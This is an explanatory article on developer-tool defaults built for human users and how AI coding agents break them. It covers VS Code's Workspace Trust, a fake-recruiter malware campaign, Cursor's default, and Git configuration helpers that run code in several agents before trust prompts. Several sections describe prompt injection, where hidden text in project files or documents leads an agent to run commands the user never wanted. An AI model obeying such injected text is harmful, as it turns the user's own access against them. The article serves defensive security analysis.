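# Developer-tool defaults that assumed a human user, and what happens when AI agents use the tools

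## What did developer tools take for granted about their users?

Developer tools are programs for writing, running, testing and publishing software. The main kinds are editors, command shells, web browsers and automated build services. Their makers choose a default for each setting, which applies unless someone changes it. They chose many of today's defaults on the assumption that a person at a keyboard would read the screen, understand it and decide whether to continue. AI coding agents now use the same tools, often with nobody watching, and some of those defaults are no longer safe.

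### The tools and their defaults

Programmers read and change source code in an editor, and most editors also run code. Dias (2021), in *Workspace Trust*, explains that Microsoft's editor, Visual Studio Code (VS Code), may execute a project's own code when it builds the project, checks its style or starts it for debugging. A shell runs the program named in a typed command and prints the result. A user can reach nearly everything on the machine that the account allows through the shell. A browser's developer features let a programmer inspect a web page, run code inside it, or let another program control the browser for testing.

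CI (continuous integration) services build, test and publish code automatically after events such as a proposed change. The code-hosting site GitHub introduced its CI service, GitHub Actions, in 2019. A project that uses it keeps one or more workflows among its own files, each made up of jobs. When an event starts a workflow, a machine called a runner carries out the jobs, which can use a token, a kind of password, to access the project. By July 2022, the hundred most-starred projects on GitHub had all adopted GitHub Actions, according to *Automatic Security Assessment of GitHub Actions Workflows* (2022).

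Defaults matter because people rarely change them. In *Do users change their settings?*, Spool (2011) describes an informal experiment in which several hundred people sent in their Microsoft Word settings files. Fewer than 5% had changed any of the 150 or more settings. Word came with automatic saving turned off, so nearly everyone worked without it, and the users Spool's team interviewed assumed Microsoft had a good reason. It was off only because a programmer had filled the settings file with zeros as a placeholder, expecting someone to supply the real defaults later, and nobody did.

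By contrast, *User Customization of a Word Processor* (Page, Johnsgard and colleagues, 1996) found that 92% of participants had customised the software in some way. The two results may be compatible, since a person can rearrange a toolbar and never look at the setting for automatic saving. Behavioral Scientist's *Defaults Are Not the Same by Default* gives three reasons why people keep defaults: they read a default as a recommendation, keeping it takes less effort than changing it, and they come to regard the preselected option as already theirs. The first reason fits Spool's interviewees well.

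Programmers often customise the software they use themselves, but the habit does not seem to extend to the permissions of a server that nobody looks at. In Spool's sample, programmers and designers had often changed more than 40% of the settings. But *An Empirical Study of Complexity, Heterogeneity, and Compliance of GitHub Actions Workflows* (2025) found that 71.2% of the workflows it examined declared no permissions for the token, and 96.3% set no time limit, which left them with GitHub's default of six hours. The most serious failings it recorded were lines that people had left out, rather than dangerous lines they had added. The study treats a missing declaration as full write access, which is probably too strong for some projects, because administrators can choose a restricted default.

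In 1975, Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder proposed "fail-safe defaults", a security rule that a system should deny access unless its design specifies conditions that permit it. Developer tools often depart from this rule for the sake of productivity, much of which Dias attributes to the broad access that programmers give them. Ruohonen (2024), in *SoK*, reviewed 148 papers on safe and secure defaults and found that most claims about how people behave towards defaults lack robust evidence. According to one of those papers, design principles rest on "tacit assumptions that were true in the past but possibly false now".

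### How a coding agent works

A coding agent is a program in which an AI model reads files, runs commands and edits code in a loop to finish a task. The model itself can only produce text, so a surrounding program, called the harness, carries out the actions it requests. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how this works in Codex CLI, OpenAI's agent for the terminal. The harness sends the model the user's request and a list of available tools. The model replies with either a final message or a tool call, such as a request to list the files in a folder. The harness carries out the call, adds the output to the conversation and sends the conversation back to the model. This repeats until the model replies with a final message. A single user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

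Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the guide to the company's coding agent, gives the example of a user asking the agent to fix failing tests. The agent runs the tests, reads the errors, searches for the relevant source files, reads and edits them, and runs the tests again. It chooses every command itself after the user's one-sentence request, and it can choose any command the user could have typed.

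The harness can insert a check between the model's request and the action. One such check is a permission prompt, which asks the user to approve an action before the tool carries it out. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, 2026) describes OpenDev, an open-source agent with manual, semi-automatic and automatic levels of approval. Bui considers approval alone insufficient for a program that can run arbitrary shell commands, and adds four other layers of protection. Claude Code has a manual mode that asks before file edits and shell commands. In recent versions, however, interactive sessions start in a mode where a second model reviews most actions and blocks those it classes as risky, without asking the user. In headless mode, the tool runs with no screen and nobody to answer a prompt. Anthropic now calls this non-interactive mode and lists CI and scripts among its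 uses.

Agents, unlike ordinary tools, are also vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an AI model wrongly treats text in a file, web page or message as instructions. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications. One candidate hides a sentence in a CV telling the model to approve it, and the model does so. A database engine can prevent the equivalent mistake by keeping commands and data apart, but a language model predicts what comes next from a single stream of text that has no such boundary. David C concludes that developers may never eliminate the problem and should limit what a model can do if an attack succeeds. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble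 social engineering, the deception of people, rather than crude commands to ignore earlier instructions.

A coding agent is considerably exposed because much of its work is reading documentation, bug reports, error messages and source code that other people wrote.

### Six assumptions

The designers of developer tools relied on at least six assumptions about the user, mostly without stating them.

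1. Someone is present to answer a question. An installer asks whether to replace an existing file, and waits.
2. Whoever issues a command meant it. A person who types the command to delete a folder wants the folder gone.
3. Whoever opens a project knows where it came from. A programmer can tell an employer's code from a stranger's download.
4. The owner of a settings file is the one who edits it. If an editor starts some extra program every morning, its user once asked for that.
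5. A person works slowly enough to notice damage. Someone who is deleting photographs one by one sees the mistake after the second.
6. A login serves only its owner's purposes. An employee who stays logged in to the company's servers all day uses them for the company's work.

Programs can make a crude check for a user by testing whether they are running in an interactive terminal, a session in which a person can see output and type answers. *Command Line Interface Guidelines*, a handbook on writing command-line programs by Prasad, Firshman and colleagues, recommends asking questions only when the test succeeds. When it fails, the program should stop and name the option that would supply the answer. But the test detects only a terminal, and the POSIX Programmer's Manual page *isatty(3p)*, which documents the test for Unix-like systems, warns that a positive result does not necessarily mean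 that a human is available. A harness can give an agent its own terminal session, in which case the program asks its question and the model types the reply.

The same handbook treats a typed command as evidence of intent. Prasad and colleagues write that a program probably doesn't need to ask for confirmation if the user has explicitly run something called "delete". This is sensible for a person, who would mostly be annoyed by another question. But a model may issue the same command because it misread an error message or followed an instruction in a file it opened.

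The assumption that settings belong to the user was weak even before agents. Many tools read project configuration, which consists of settings files that are stored in a project, travel with it and change how tools behave there. Prasad and colleagues recommend that project configuration override the user's own settings, and Claude Code follows the same order. A team that wants everybody to use one coding style needs something like this, but it also means a stranger's file can override the user's settings. Claude Code doesn't apply some of a project's settings until the user accepts the folder.

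Prasad and colleagues describe work at the command line as a conversation in which the user types something, gets an error, adjusts and tries again. Each pause gives the user a chance to check what is happening. An agent goes through the same exchange without the pauses, perhaps hundreds of times for one request. The user can interrupt at any moment, but has to be watching to know when. Claude Code takes a snapshot of each file before editing it so that the user can go back, but Anthropic notes that these snapshots cannot reverse actions on remote systems such as databases.

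### One ordinary task

Suppose a programmer wants to fix a bug in an open-source library, a collection of code that other projects reuse. The work has five steps. At each step, the tools made different assumptions about their user, and human programmers met some of them better than others.

The programmer first fetches a copy of the project. A person has usually chosen the project, seen its page and formed some idea of who maintains it, so the assumption that the user knows where the code came from holds reasonably well. It also holds for an agent if the user named the project. But if the agent found the address in a search result or in another project's documentation, it doesn't know who maintains the project, and perhaps nobody else involved does either.

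When the programmer next opens the project, the editor reads configuration that somebody else wrote, so the assumption that users write their own settings fails for a person too. The person was protected by knowing where the project came from, and VS Code's Workspace Trust feature also asks whether they trust that source. An agent running in headless mode did not write the settings either, and nobody is there to answer the question. It may also load instruction files from the project straight into the model's conversation, and those files are a natural place for prompt injection.

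The library also needs packages, which are pieces of other people's software. Installing a package can immediately run code from it through an install script. The tool treats the install command as proof that the user wanted to install the package and run its code. This was only partly true of human programmers, who meant to install the packages but had rarely read them. It is even less true when an agent runs the command, because the user asked for a repaired library and the agent inferred, possibly from text that an outsider controls, that a certain package was necessary.

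Running the tests executes the project's code under the programmer's account. A person can watch the output and stop a run that looks wrong, so the assumption about speed roughly holds. An agent may run the tests, change a file and run them again several times before anyone checks. The assumption about logins is doubtful whoever starts the tests, since the code can reach whatever the account can reach. With an agent, the model also determines how that access is used.

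Finally the programmer submits the change, and GitHub accepts it because the login is valid. A person has normally written the change or at least read it, so a valid login usually means they intended to submit it. An agent submits with inherited authority, the access it has because it runs under its user's account and logins. Its login is just as valid, but doesn't show whether the user wanted this particular change. The submission may then start a CI job on a machine where no one was ever present to answer questions. The job's designers assumed that a person had made a deliberate decision earlier, but an agent may have submitted the change without one.

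Several of these weaknesses were public knowledge well before coding agents became common. Dias wrote in 2021 that contributing to a project means trusting its authors, because installing, building, testing and debugging all run their code. In the attacks he described, he wrote, the tools were "working as they were designed". *Automatic Security Assessment of GitHub Actions Workflows* examined in 2022 how attackers could compromise projects through their workflows. Ruohonen cites complaints from 2010 about default passwords and from 2012 about insecure settings in Windows and Linux. An agent's presence in an incident therefore does not show that the agent caused it. A malicious package that steals passwords when installed would also steal them from a careful programmer who typed the command by hand.

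## Who was meant to check a project before the editor ran its code?

Whoever opened the project was meant to check it. VS Code can run code that arrived with a project, sometimes as soon as the folder is open, and it cannot tell whether that code is malicious. Since 2021 it has relied on users to say whether they trust the project's authors. Fake recruiters have persuaded developers to trust malicious projects, and the AI editor Cursor ships with the trust prompt turned off. Coding agents make the check harder because even text that can't run as code can influence a model that reads it.

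### How opening a folder can run code

Most project folders contain configuration alongside the source code, and several kinds of configuration name programs for the editor to start. In VS Code, a task is a saved command, such as one that builds the project. The project's author can make it an automatic task, which starts when someone opens the folder. Debug settings name the program VS Code should start when the user begins debugging, and sometimes a task to run first. Dias points out that such a build task can include a step unrelated to building.

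A project can also run code in less obvious ways. Its settings can tell the editor which linter to use, meaning the program that checks code for mistakes and inconsistent style. If the project includes a malicious linter, a simple edit may be enough to load it. Extensions, the add-ons that users install to support a programming language or tool, also read project configuration and act on it. Many of them start a language server, a separate program that analyses the project and supplies suggestions and error messages as the user types. Opening a folder just to look around may therefore start several programs that the user didn't ask for.

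### One question instead of many

At first, VS Code's developers added a separate warning each time someone reported another of these routes, an approach Dias calls "a losing battle". Interactive notebooks got one warning, and the linter ESLint, which ran as soon as a project loaded, got another. Users saw several slightly different prompts, none of which covered the whole project.

Workspace Trust, which arrived with version 1.57 in 2021, replaced the separate warnings with one prompt asking whether the user trusts whoever wrote the files in the folder. If the user says yes, the editor and its extensions work normally and the prompt does not appear again for that folder. If the user says no, the folder opens in Restricted Mode, where the user can still read and edit the code.

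According to VS Code's current documentation, Restricted Mode switches off or limits tasks, debugging, the terminal, project settings, extensions and AI agents. It restricts the terminal because a shell may run code it finds in the folder where it starts. VS Code ignores only the project settings that could cause harm, such as those that point to a program. It disables any extension whose author has not declared support for Restricted Mode, and some of the others run with fewer features. A user who tries to run a task, start the debugger or open a terminal gets the trust prompt.

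The editor can't judge a project's code, so its prompt asks the user about the people behind it. Dias reasons that users know where a project came from, which is information the editor lacks. In his examples, the user's own code is fine, an employer's is probably fine, a friend's "depends", and a stranger's is definitely not fine. This shortcut is reasonable, but a user can know the authors well without knowing what is in the folder, and an honest author may have accepted a bad contribution or lost control of an account.

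The team first tried a less intrusive design, which opened new folders in Restricted Mode with little notice and prompted only when a feature needed trust. Testers ignored the notification. In user studies, people thought they had broken something and spent their time trying to fix the editor. The team therefore chose a dialog that blocked the window as soon as someone opened a new folder. To make the dialog appear less often, they added a checkbox for trusting the parent folder and everything in it. If someone keeps all their projects in one folder, checking that box also trusts whatever they download there later.

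### The fake recruiters

The best-documented failure of the trust prompt involved human developers, not coding agents. In March 2026, Microsoft described Contagious Interview, a campaign against software developers that has been active since at least December 2022. The attackers pose as recruiters from cryptocurrency trading firms or AI companies. Like a real employer, they contact a developer, hold technical discussions, assign a project that the developer has to download and run, and follow up on it. One such project was disguised as a blockchain game.

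Originally the victims followed instructions to run the malicious package themselves. In more recent cases the attackers have used VS Code's tasks, as Xhaflaire (2026) describes in *Threat Actors Expand Abuse of Microsoft Visual Studio Code*, a report for the security company Jamf. When the victim opens the project, VS Code shows the trust prompt. If the victim accepts, the editor processes the project's task file, which can start a command that fetches a backdoor, a program that gives the attackers continuing control of the machine. Xhaflaire notes that others have attributed the campaign to a group working for North Korea. According to Microsoft, the attackers look for passwords, cryptocurrency wallets, signing keys and cloud logins, and a developer's machine often also gives them access to the employer's source code and build systems.

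Workspace Trust worked as its designers intended here. Nothing ran until the victim answered the prompt, and its question was the right one. But the attackers had spent days or weeks preparing the victim to say yes. A candidate who has spoken to the recruiter has some evidence that the project's authors are genuine, and refusing might mean failing to finish the assignment for a job they want. Neither report gives the number of candidates who refused, so we know that persuasion can defeat the prompt but not how often the prompt stops an attack.

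Both reports recommend reviewing a project before trusting it, and Microsoft also advises doing interview assignments on an isolated machine that holds no company logins. Isolation seems more dependable, since it still helps when the reviewer misses something.

### Cursor turned the question off

Cursor is an AI code editor that Anysphere built from VS Code's source code. It inherited both tasks and Workspace Trust, but Anysphere turned Workspace Trust off by default. Oasis Security's *Open Repo, Get Pwned (Cursor RCE)* (10 September 2025) reported that a project's automatic tasks therefore ran as soon as a user opened the folder, without a trust prompt. In VS Code, the same tasks would have waited until the user granted trust, as they did for the victims of Contagious Interview.

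Imperva's *Cursor’s Magic Comes with a Catch*, which described a related problem in 2024, found that someone had already raised the default publicly in November 2023. The maintainer replied that Workspace Trust was off by default and that users could turn it on.

Cursor still leaves Workspace Trust off by default because it disables AI and other features. The company gave Oasis this reason and promised new guidance without mentioning a change to the default, as Help Net Security's *Default Cursor setting can be exploited to run malicious code* (2025) reports. An earlier version of Cursor's *Agent Security* page explained that people typically used Cursor for these features. The current version reads, "Restricted mode breaks AI features." The page recommends a basic text editor for projects that the user doesn't trust, and notes that organisations can turn Workspace Trust on for all their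 staff.

The factual part of this argument is sound, since agents do not run in VS Code's Restricted Mode either. An AI editor that opened every new project with AI turned off would annoy most of its customers. The advice to use another editor is weaker, because it helps only users who have already thought to ask whether they trust the project, and the trust prompt is meant to raise that question. Few people look for a setting they have never heard of, as Spool's Word users showed. Cursor requires approval by default before its agent runs a terminal command, but that check does not cover tasks the editor starts by itself.

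Other companies have avoided choosing between AI and a trust prompt. IBM's documentation for its coding agent Bob describes a restricted mode in which the agent can work in an untrusted folder but ignores the project's own settings and asks before every tool call, even if the user has turned on auto-approval everywhere else. Cursor's terminal agent also shows a trust prompt, according to a feature request on the company's forum, so Cursor evidently doesn't object to the prompt in all of its products. A prompt is useful only if nothing runs before it. Mascellino (2026), in *Cursor Security Bug Allowed Repositories to Execute Commands Pre Trust*, reported a flaw, since fixed, that let projects run commands in Cursor before the user had trusted them.

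By contrast, Zed, another code editor, made its default stricter after two vulnerability reports from Aaron Portnoy of the security company Mindgard. Its developers acknowledged that opening a project could download and run programs named in the project's settings. In *Zed Moves Toward Secure-by-Default*, Swanson (2025) announced in December that new projects would open in Restricted Mode. Until the user grants trust, Zed doesn't apply the project's settings, start the language servers they name, or start MCP servers, which give an AI model extra tools. Swanson concedes that some users will find the extra step a nuisance, and Zed lets them trust all projects automatically.

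### What VS Code changed in 2026

Xhaflaire's report set off a long discussion on the forum Hacker News. Visual Studio Magazine's *VS Code Team Member Blames User Trust Decisions in Repo-Based Attacks* reported the replies of Daniel Imms, a member of the VS Code team. Imms said that users who accept the prompt are setting aside the protection, but also that the team planned to change the default for automatic tasks in version 1.109. Some of his critics doubted that the prompt gave people enough information. One had used VS Code for years and still didn't know exactly what Restricted Mode was.

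The change shipped on 4 February 2026. According to Visual Studio Code's release notes, *January 2026 (version 1.109)* (2026), automatic tasks are now off by default, though users can turn them back on in their own settings. Trusting a project is no longer enough to start its tasks, which removes the step that the fake recruiters relied on.

How much this helps is debatable. Imms had warned before the release that anyone who trusts a malicious project remains exposed, because trust also lets extensions act on the project's files in ways the editor can't predict. The recruiters' older method, asking the candidate to run the package, still works. An update to the same version also added a preview of hooks, which are commands that run at fixed points in an agent's session. Hooks have good uses, including blocking dangerous commands, but VS Code can read their definitions from a project's files,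 which gives a project another way to run code.

The larger change came in June. Until then, the trust dialog interrupted users before they could look at a folder's contents, according to the notes for version 1.126 of Visual Studio Code (2026). Now a new folder opens in Restricted Mode with a banner across the top, and the user can read the code before granting trust. The team also removed a button that trusted the whole parent folder, because it looked like the ordinary trust button and was easy to click by mistake.

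This default is much closer to Saltzer and Schroeder's rule. A user who ignores the banner stays in Restricted Mode, whereas users had to answer the old dialog when they had seen nothing of the project and mostly wanted to get on with their work. In 2021, Dias mentioned that he had already set up his own editor this way. As late as January 2026, Imms wrote that he "highly doubt[ed]" proposals to open everything in Restricted Mode would ever be adopted, because they would confuse people and change the experience too much.

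His doubt was reasonable, because the new behaviour resembles the quiet design that failed in testing before the 2021 launch. A banner is harder to overlook than the small icons and badges in those early versions, and many programmers have now at least heard of Restricted Mode. But there are no new user studies in the release notes, and people who find that much of the editor doesn't work may learn to click the trust button straight away.

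### When an agent reads the project

The advice to review a project before trusting it is based on the idea that only the parts that can run are dangerous. Xhaflaire tells developers to look particularly at task files, install scripts and the file that lists a project's packages. A patient person can check these in a small project. They don't need to check the documentation, because a text file does nothing when a person opens it.

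When an agent works on a project, a text file can matter as much as a task. VS Code's documentation warns that an agent may pull any file into the model's conversation, so any file could carry a prompt injection. Imms made the same point about a malicious project whose only harmful content is hidden text in a documentation file. If a user trusts such a project and asks the agent to fix a bug, the agent may read the documentation to learn how the project works. The hidden text may then lead the model to request a command that the user never wanted. The user has already answered the trust prompt by then, so whether the command runs depends on permission prompts, auto-approval rules and any sandbox.

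To rule out text that might mislead a model, a reviewer would have to read every file, including the ones that look harmless, and recognise such text. VS Code doesn't let an agent do this review in Restricted Mode, which is sensible because the agent could be misled by the same text.

The trust prompt also combines decisions that users might prefer to make separately. In VS Code, someone who only wants an agent to explain an unfamiliar project must first trust the folder, which also enables debugging and the full set of extensions. Snowflake's agent application, CoCo Desktop, similarly does not run the agent or load the project's instruction files until the user trusts the folder. This is cautious, but it gives programmers who rely on an agent to read unfamiliar code a new reason to grant trust, because in Restricted Mode they would have to read it themselves. IBM's approach avoids that pressure,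 but it requires many more permission prompts and lets the model read text that nobody has checked.

VS Code also remembers a user's decision to trust a folder, even though the files change with every update from other contributors and every edit an agent makes. Docker's documentation on running agents in sandboxes advises users to treat files that an agent has changed like a proposed change from an untrusted contributor, and to review them before trusting them outside the sandbox. The files it lists include the editor's task definitions. A user's decision to trust the original authors did not cover an agent that joined them later, and VS Code does not show the trust prompt again when one does.

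The question largely doesn't cover extensions either. According to VS Code's documentation, Workspace Trust cannot stop a malicious extension from running code and ignoring Restricted Mode. On 29 October 2026, Cursor's *Security notice* reported that a fake version of Anthropic's Claude Code extension had appeared in Cursor's extension marketplace and affected at most 5,000 users. Those users could have installed it even if they were careful about every folder they opened. VS Code now waits two hours before automatically installing a newly published version of an extension (GitHub, 2026), which gives others some time to spot a bad one.

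The prompt also burdens people who use agents in many folders. The user who posted the request on Cursor's forum was one of them, and did not want to answer the prompt in each folder. Cursor's terminal agent already had an option to grant trust in advance, but it worked only in headless mode, and the user wanted it in interactive sessions too. In headless mode such an option is hard to avoid, and whoever writes the script decides on trust beforehand, possibly for projects they have never opened.

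## Why did coding agents bring back a Git problem that editors had fixed?

Coding agents run Git automatically when they start, just as editors did before 2021. Git can start programs named in a project's configuration, so a tool that calls Git in a stranger's folder may run the stranger's code. VS Code and the JetBrains editors solved this by waiting to run Git until the user trusted the folder. Several agents didn't wait, and some later fixes have covered only one Git setting or one call at a time, so the flaw has returned.

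### Settings that name programs

Git, the standard version-control program, records the changes to a project so that programmers can compare versions, undo mistakes and combine their work. A repository is a project that Git tracks. Git keeps its records in a hidden folder inside the repository, along with the repository's own settings. According to Sonar, which makes code-checking software, Git reads the settings for the whole machine first, then the user's, then the repository's, and each set overrides the one before.

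Some of these settings name a helper program for Git to start, such as one that compares two versions of a file or connects to a server. Git has supported one such helper since January 2018. It saves time by reporting which files have changed, and Git starts it during many ordinary operations, even a check for changes.

This was reasonable when the owner of a repository wrote its configuration and ran Git by hand, because the owner had chosen any helper that started. Other people's settings rarely got in, because programmers usually obtain someone else's repository by cloning it, which downloads the files and their history but creates a new local configuration. Steven explains in *Git honours embedded bare repos, and exploitation via core.fsmonitor* (March 2022) that cloning is meant to be safe. When a flaw disclosed in 2014 let a server overwrite files in the hidden folder, Git's developers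 treated it as a vulnerability, but they regard the settings that name programs as features.

Cloning gives no protection if the repository arrives as ordinary files, for example in an archive or on a USB stick. The hidden folder comes with them, along with any settings the previous owner left in it.

Git's developers were discussing a version of this problem in 2017. In a mailing list message that Steven quotes, one developer imagined a user of a shared computer asking an administrator to look at a repository that was behaving strangely. When the administrator ran Git there, Git would start a program of the user's choosing with the administrator's access. Another developer replied that a great many settings could have this effect, and warned that anyone who marked the dangerous ones individually would probably miss some, while forbidding them would affect a lot of people. Much of what went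 wrong in 2026 involved dangerous settings that had been missed in this way.

### How editors fixed it

In 2021, Steven and two researchers at Sonar independently found that many tools ran Git without the user asking for it. Some shells ran Git to show the state of the current repository beside the cursor, so entering a folder could run code. Editors ran it to show which files had changed. VS Code already had Workspace Trust, but its developers had declared that its built-in Git extension could run in untrusted folders. Sonar saw the editor start Git several times before the trust prompt appeared.

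Microsoft fixed this flaw, CVE-2021-43891, in December 2021. VS Code now doesn't run Git until the user trusts the folder. JetBrains, whose editors include IntelliJ IDEA, adopted the same rule that month and added its own trust prompt. Steven identifies the JetBrains flaw as CVE-2022-24345. Sonar gives CVE-2022-24346, apparently by mistake, since Rapid7's *JetBrains IntelliJ IDEA* (2022) lists that number for a different flaw involving characters that reverse the direction of text.

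GitHub did not adopt this fix in its Atom editor and decided to accept the risk. The developers of the fish shell chose a different fix, overriding the risky setting whenever fish ran Git. By March 2022, both of the fixes that agent makers would later use were public.

Some vendors told Steven that running Git in an untrustworthy folder shouldn't be dangerous, and that Git itself ought to change. A single fix in Git would have protected every tool that calls it, including agents that nobody had built yet. But the conclusion of Sonar's discussions with Git's maintainers was that Git would always have features an attacker could exploit in an untrustworthy folder, and that users would have to change their expectations. Steven largely agreed, although he understood why vendors wanted a single fix and thought Git might eventually provide one.

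Git did make two narrower changes in 2022. GitHub's *Git security vulnerability announced* (2022) describes the first, which was for computers with several users. One user could leave a repository in a shared location, and another user's Git would read its settings.

The second change concerned bare repositories, which contain Git's own records without a working copy of the project. If someone puts a bare repository inside an ordinary one, cloning the ordinary one does copy the bare repository's configuration. Choo (2022) raised the problem with other Git developers in April, on behalf of a group at Google, in *Bare repositories in the working tree are a security risk*. Since October 2022, Git has been able to refuse to use these embedded repositories, but only if the user turns this protection on.

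### What agents do when they start

A model starts a session without information about the user's project, so the harness collects some basic facts for it. The harness typically runs Git to find which branch, or line of development, the user is working on and which files have changed, then adds the results to the model's conversation. No permission prompt appears because the harness runs Git directly, without a request from the model.

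An early sign of trouble came in September 2025, when GitLab's *CVE-2025-59041* (2025) reported that Claude Code built a shell command at startup from the email address in the repository's Git configuration. A specially written address could make the shell run something else before the user had accepted the trust prompt. The flaw was in Claude Code rather than Git, because the address was only text until Claude Code put it in a command. Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 1.0.105.

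Sonar then found the older problem in Claude Code too. *Arbitrary code execution and Claude Code CLI* (Nizry, April 2026) reports that the agent ran Git before it showed the trust prompt. In November 2025, Anthropic moved one Git operation to after the prompt. Nizry found that a later version still ran five others before it, and that a different setting made one of them dangerous too. Anthropic had fixed this by 16 December 2025. Nizry also found that Claude Code applied some of the project's own agent settings before the prompt. That flaw was worse in one respect, because those settings are ordinary project files and are copied when someone clones the repository.

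On 1 September 2026 the company Manifold Security published a wider set of findings under the name GitSpawn. *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents* (2026), from the security news site The Hacker News (not the forum Hacker News), reports eight findings in seven agents. Claude Code had two, and Codex, Cursor, Hermes Agent, Qwen Code, Grok Build and the open-source goose had one each. Four were still unpatched at publication. The helper program ran with the user's full access, outside the agent's sandbox and without a permission prompt.

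Manifold wrote, "The vulnerability is not in the model, or in anything new." In goose, the program ran before the agent contacted a model, according to the goose developers' advisory. Even a model immune to prompt injection would not have stopped it.

According to Manifold, a hostile repository does nothing if the user clones it or downloads updates to it through Git, so the attacker has to get a complete folder to the victim. This makes GitSpawn considerably narrower than an attack that works on anyone who clones a project. Digital Matters' *GitSpawn* (2026) argues that people may still trust the riskier source. A web agency that takes over an old site often receives it as a folder from the client or the previous developer, and may consider that safer than cloning from an unfamiliar address, even though this attack works through the folder and not the clone.

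grith's *A Git Config Key Ran Code in Seven Coding Agents* suggests that the agents' makers didn't know the history of the mistake, which editors had corrected in 2021, and points out that even Manifold's post doesn't cite Steven. This probably explains part of why the makers repeated the mistake. Several researchers reported the same flaws independently, which suggests that the flaws were easy to find for anyone who looked.

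But it can't be the whole explanation. Nizry had compared the Claude Code flaw to the VS Code one in April, and Anthropic had already fixed Claude Code once. According to The Hacker News, a version released on 25 June 2026 was again running Git too early. Nizry also remarked that discussions of agent security concentrate on new risks, such as prompt injection, and this seems a better explanation. Permission prompts and sandboxes control the model's actions, and it is easy to forget that the harness also runs commands of its own.

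### Waiting for trust or cleaning each call

The two fixes fail in different ways. VS Code doesn't run Git at all until the user trusts the folder. Its developers don't need to know which settings are dangerous, and the same restriction covers anything they later add to the Git extension. However, users see no Git information in a new folder until they trust it, and they lose the protection if they trust the wrong folder. This method also needs someone to answer the trust prompt, so a tool in headless mode must either do without Git or assume the folder is trusted.

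Overriding the risky settings avoids both difficulties, because the agent can use Git straight away and nobody has to make a decision. But the developers need a complete list of risky settings, and the fix protects only the Git calls they apply it to. paddo (2026), an independent developer, points out in *Opening the Folder Was the Exploit* that they must apply it again in every new feature that runs Git. This step is easy to miss because a feature without the fix works normally in testing, since the testers' own repositories contain no malicious settings. paddo attributes the second Claude Code finding to such an omission.

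OpenAI's experience with Codex shows how hard it is to complete the list. The company published three CVEs on the day of Manifold's post, crediting three unrelated research groups. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-19592* (2026) covers the helper that reports changed files, which Codex had failed to disable when it collected information about a repository. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-19590* (2026) covers the setting that tells Git where to find hooks, which are scripts that Git runs at certain points in its work. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-19593* (2026) covers programs that convert files as Git reads or stores them.

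That last flaw was also an entry in Pwn2Own, a contest where researchers demonstrate attacks on current software, according to Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) OpenAI Codex External Control of System or Configuration Setting* (2026). OpenAI has fixed all three flaws. OpenCVE does not show any of them in the US government's catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have used.

Sonar warned in 2022 that a list of safe settings would be very hard to draw up, and recommended that tools turn off automatic Git features by default. Nizry likewise prefers to require the user's approval for anything that might run commands. The evidence mostly supports them, but waiting for trust has to cover every operation that might run commands. Anthropic's November 2025 update failed because it postponed one Git operation until the user granted trust but still let the others run earlier. VS Code's fix worked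 better largely because it postponed the whole extension.

Developers could make the other repair sturdier in a similar way, by sending every Git call through one piece of code that applies the overrides. Anthropic may now do something close to this. grith searched the program files of recent Claude Code versions, found text that overrides several risky settings, and infers that the agent protects every Git call it makes. That inference is reasonable but unproven, because finding the text doesn't show which features use it.

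grith, which sells a product for supervising agents, also tested the protection that Git introduced in 2022. It stopped a buried bare repository, as intended, but had no effect on an ordinary repository that arrived with hostile settings. People who turned it on after reading about GitSpawn may therefore believe that they are safer than they are.

An agent maker can both wait for trust and override settings. Waiting covers settings that nobody has thought of, and overriding helps when no user is there to ask.

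### Which agents have a fix

| Agent | Status of the GitSpawn findings |
| --- | --- |
| Claude Code, first finding | Fixed in version 2.1.196 |
| Claude Code, second finding | Unpatched on 1 September 2026; probably fixed since |
| Codex | Fixed in version 0.131.0 of the terminal agent, and in the desktop versions |
| Cursor | Fixed |
| goose | Fixed in version 1.44.0 |
| Hermes Agent | Unpatched on 1 September 2026; fixed since in the source code |
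| Qwen Code | Unpatched on 1 September 2026 |
| Grok Build | Unpatched on 1 September 2026 |

Most of these entries come from The Hacker News, which reported Manifold's own retests. VulnCheck's *Hermes Agent 0.18.2* lists the later fix for Hermes Agent.

It is less clear whether Anthropic has fixed the second Claude Code finding. Manifold confirmed it in version 2.1.252, and grith found the protective text in version 2.1.263, the oldest version it had. If grith's inference is right, Anthropic fixed the problem after 2.1.252 and no later than 2.1.263. Digital Matters still described the finding as unresolved in an article dated 28 September, but parts of the article appear to date from earlier that month, and it reports no test of its own.

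paddo read Anthropic's release notes for the two fixed versions and every later one, and found no mention of Git or the trust prompt. When paddo tested the first finding on version 2.1.259, in headless mode and in an untrusted folder, the helper program did not run.

### After the user says yes

Waiting for trust only delays when a project can run code. Datadog Security Labs' *Before the first prompt* (August 2026) examined the period after a user trusts a folder but before they send the agent its first request. Both Codex and Claude Code could already be running programs chosen by the project during this time, when users might expect the agent to be idle.

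Codex has a second check for agent hooks, which a project can define as it can in VS Code. OpenAI tightened the rules in three steps:

- Version 0.122 stopped loading hooks from untrusted projects.
- Version 0.129 began to store a fingerprint of each hook's definition, and to skip the hook until the user had reviewed that exact definition. The rule exempts hooks from centrally managed configuration.
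- Version 0.131 added a full review screen at startup.

Unlike an ordinary trust prompt, Codex requires a new review if someone changes a hook's definition, because the fingerprint no longer matches. But the fingerprint covers only the definition, so if the hook runs a script, someone can rewrite the script without triggering a review.

Datadog's researchers found that a malicious project could get the same result without a hook, by defining an MCP server for Codex. Some MCP servers are remote services, but others are programs that Codex starts on the user's own machine. Codex started such a program as soon as the trusted project opened, even if the model never used its tools, and the hook review did not apply to it.

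Environment settings are named values that a program receives when it starts and that can change how it behaves. In Claude Code, a project's environment settings could affect which program ran when the agent tried to call Git. The researchers used these settings to make the agent run a program supplied by the project instead.

Neither result bypassed the trust prompt, because the user had accepted it, and both companies tell people to open only projects they trust. Still, by adding a second review, OpenAI acknowledged that a person who trusts a folder may not want everything in it to run. A local MCP server is also a program that starts automatically, so it should probably get as much scrutiny as a hook.

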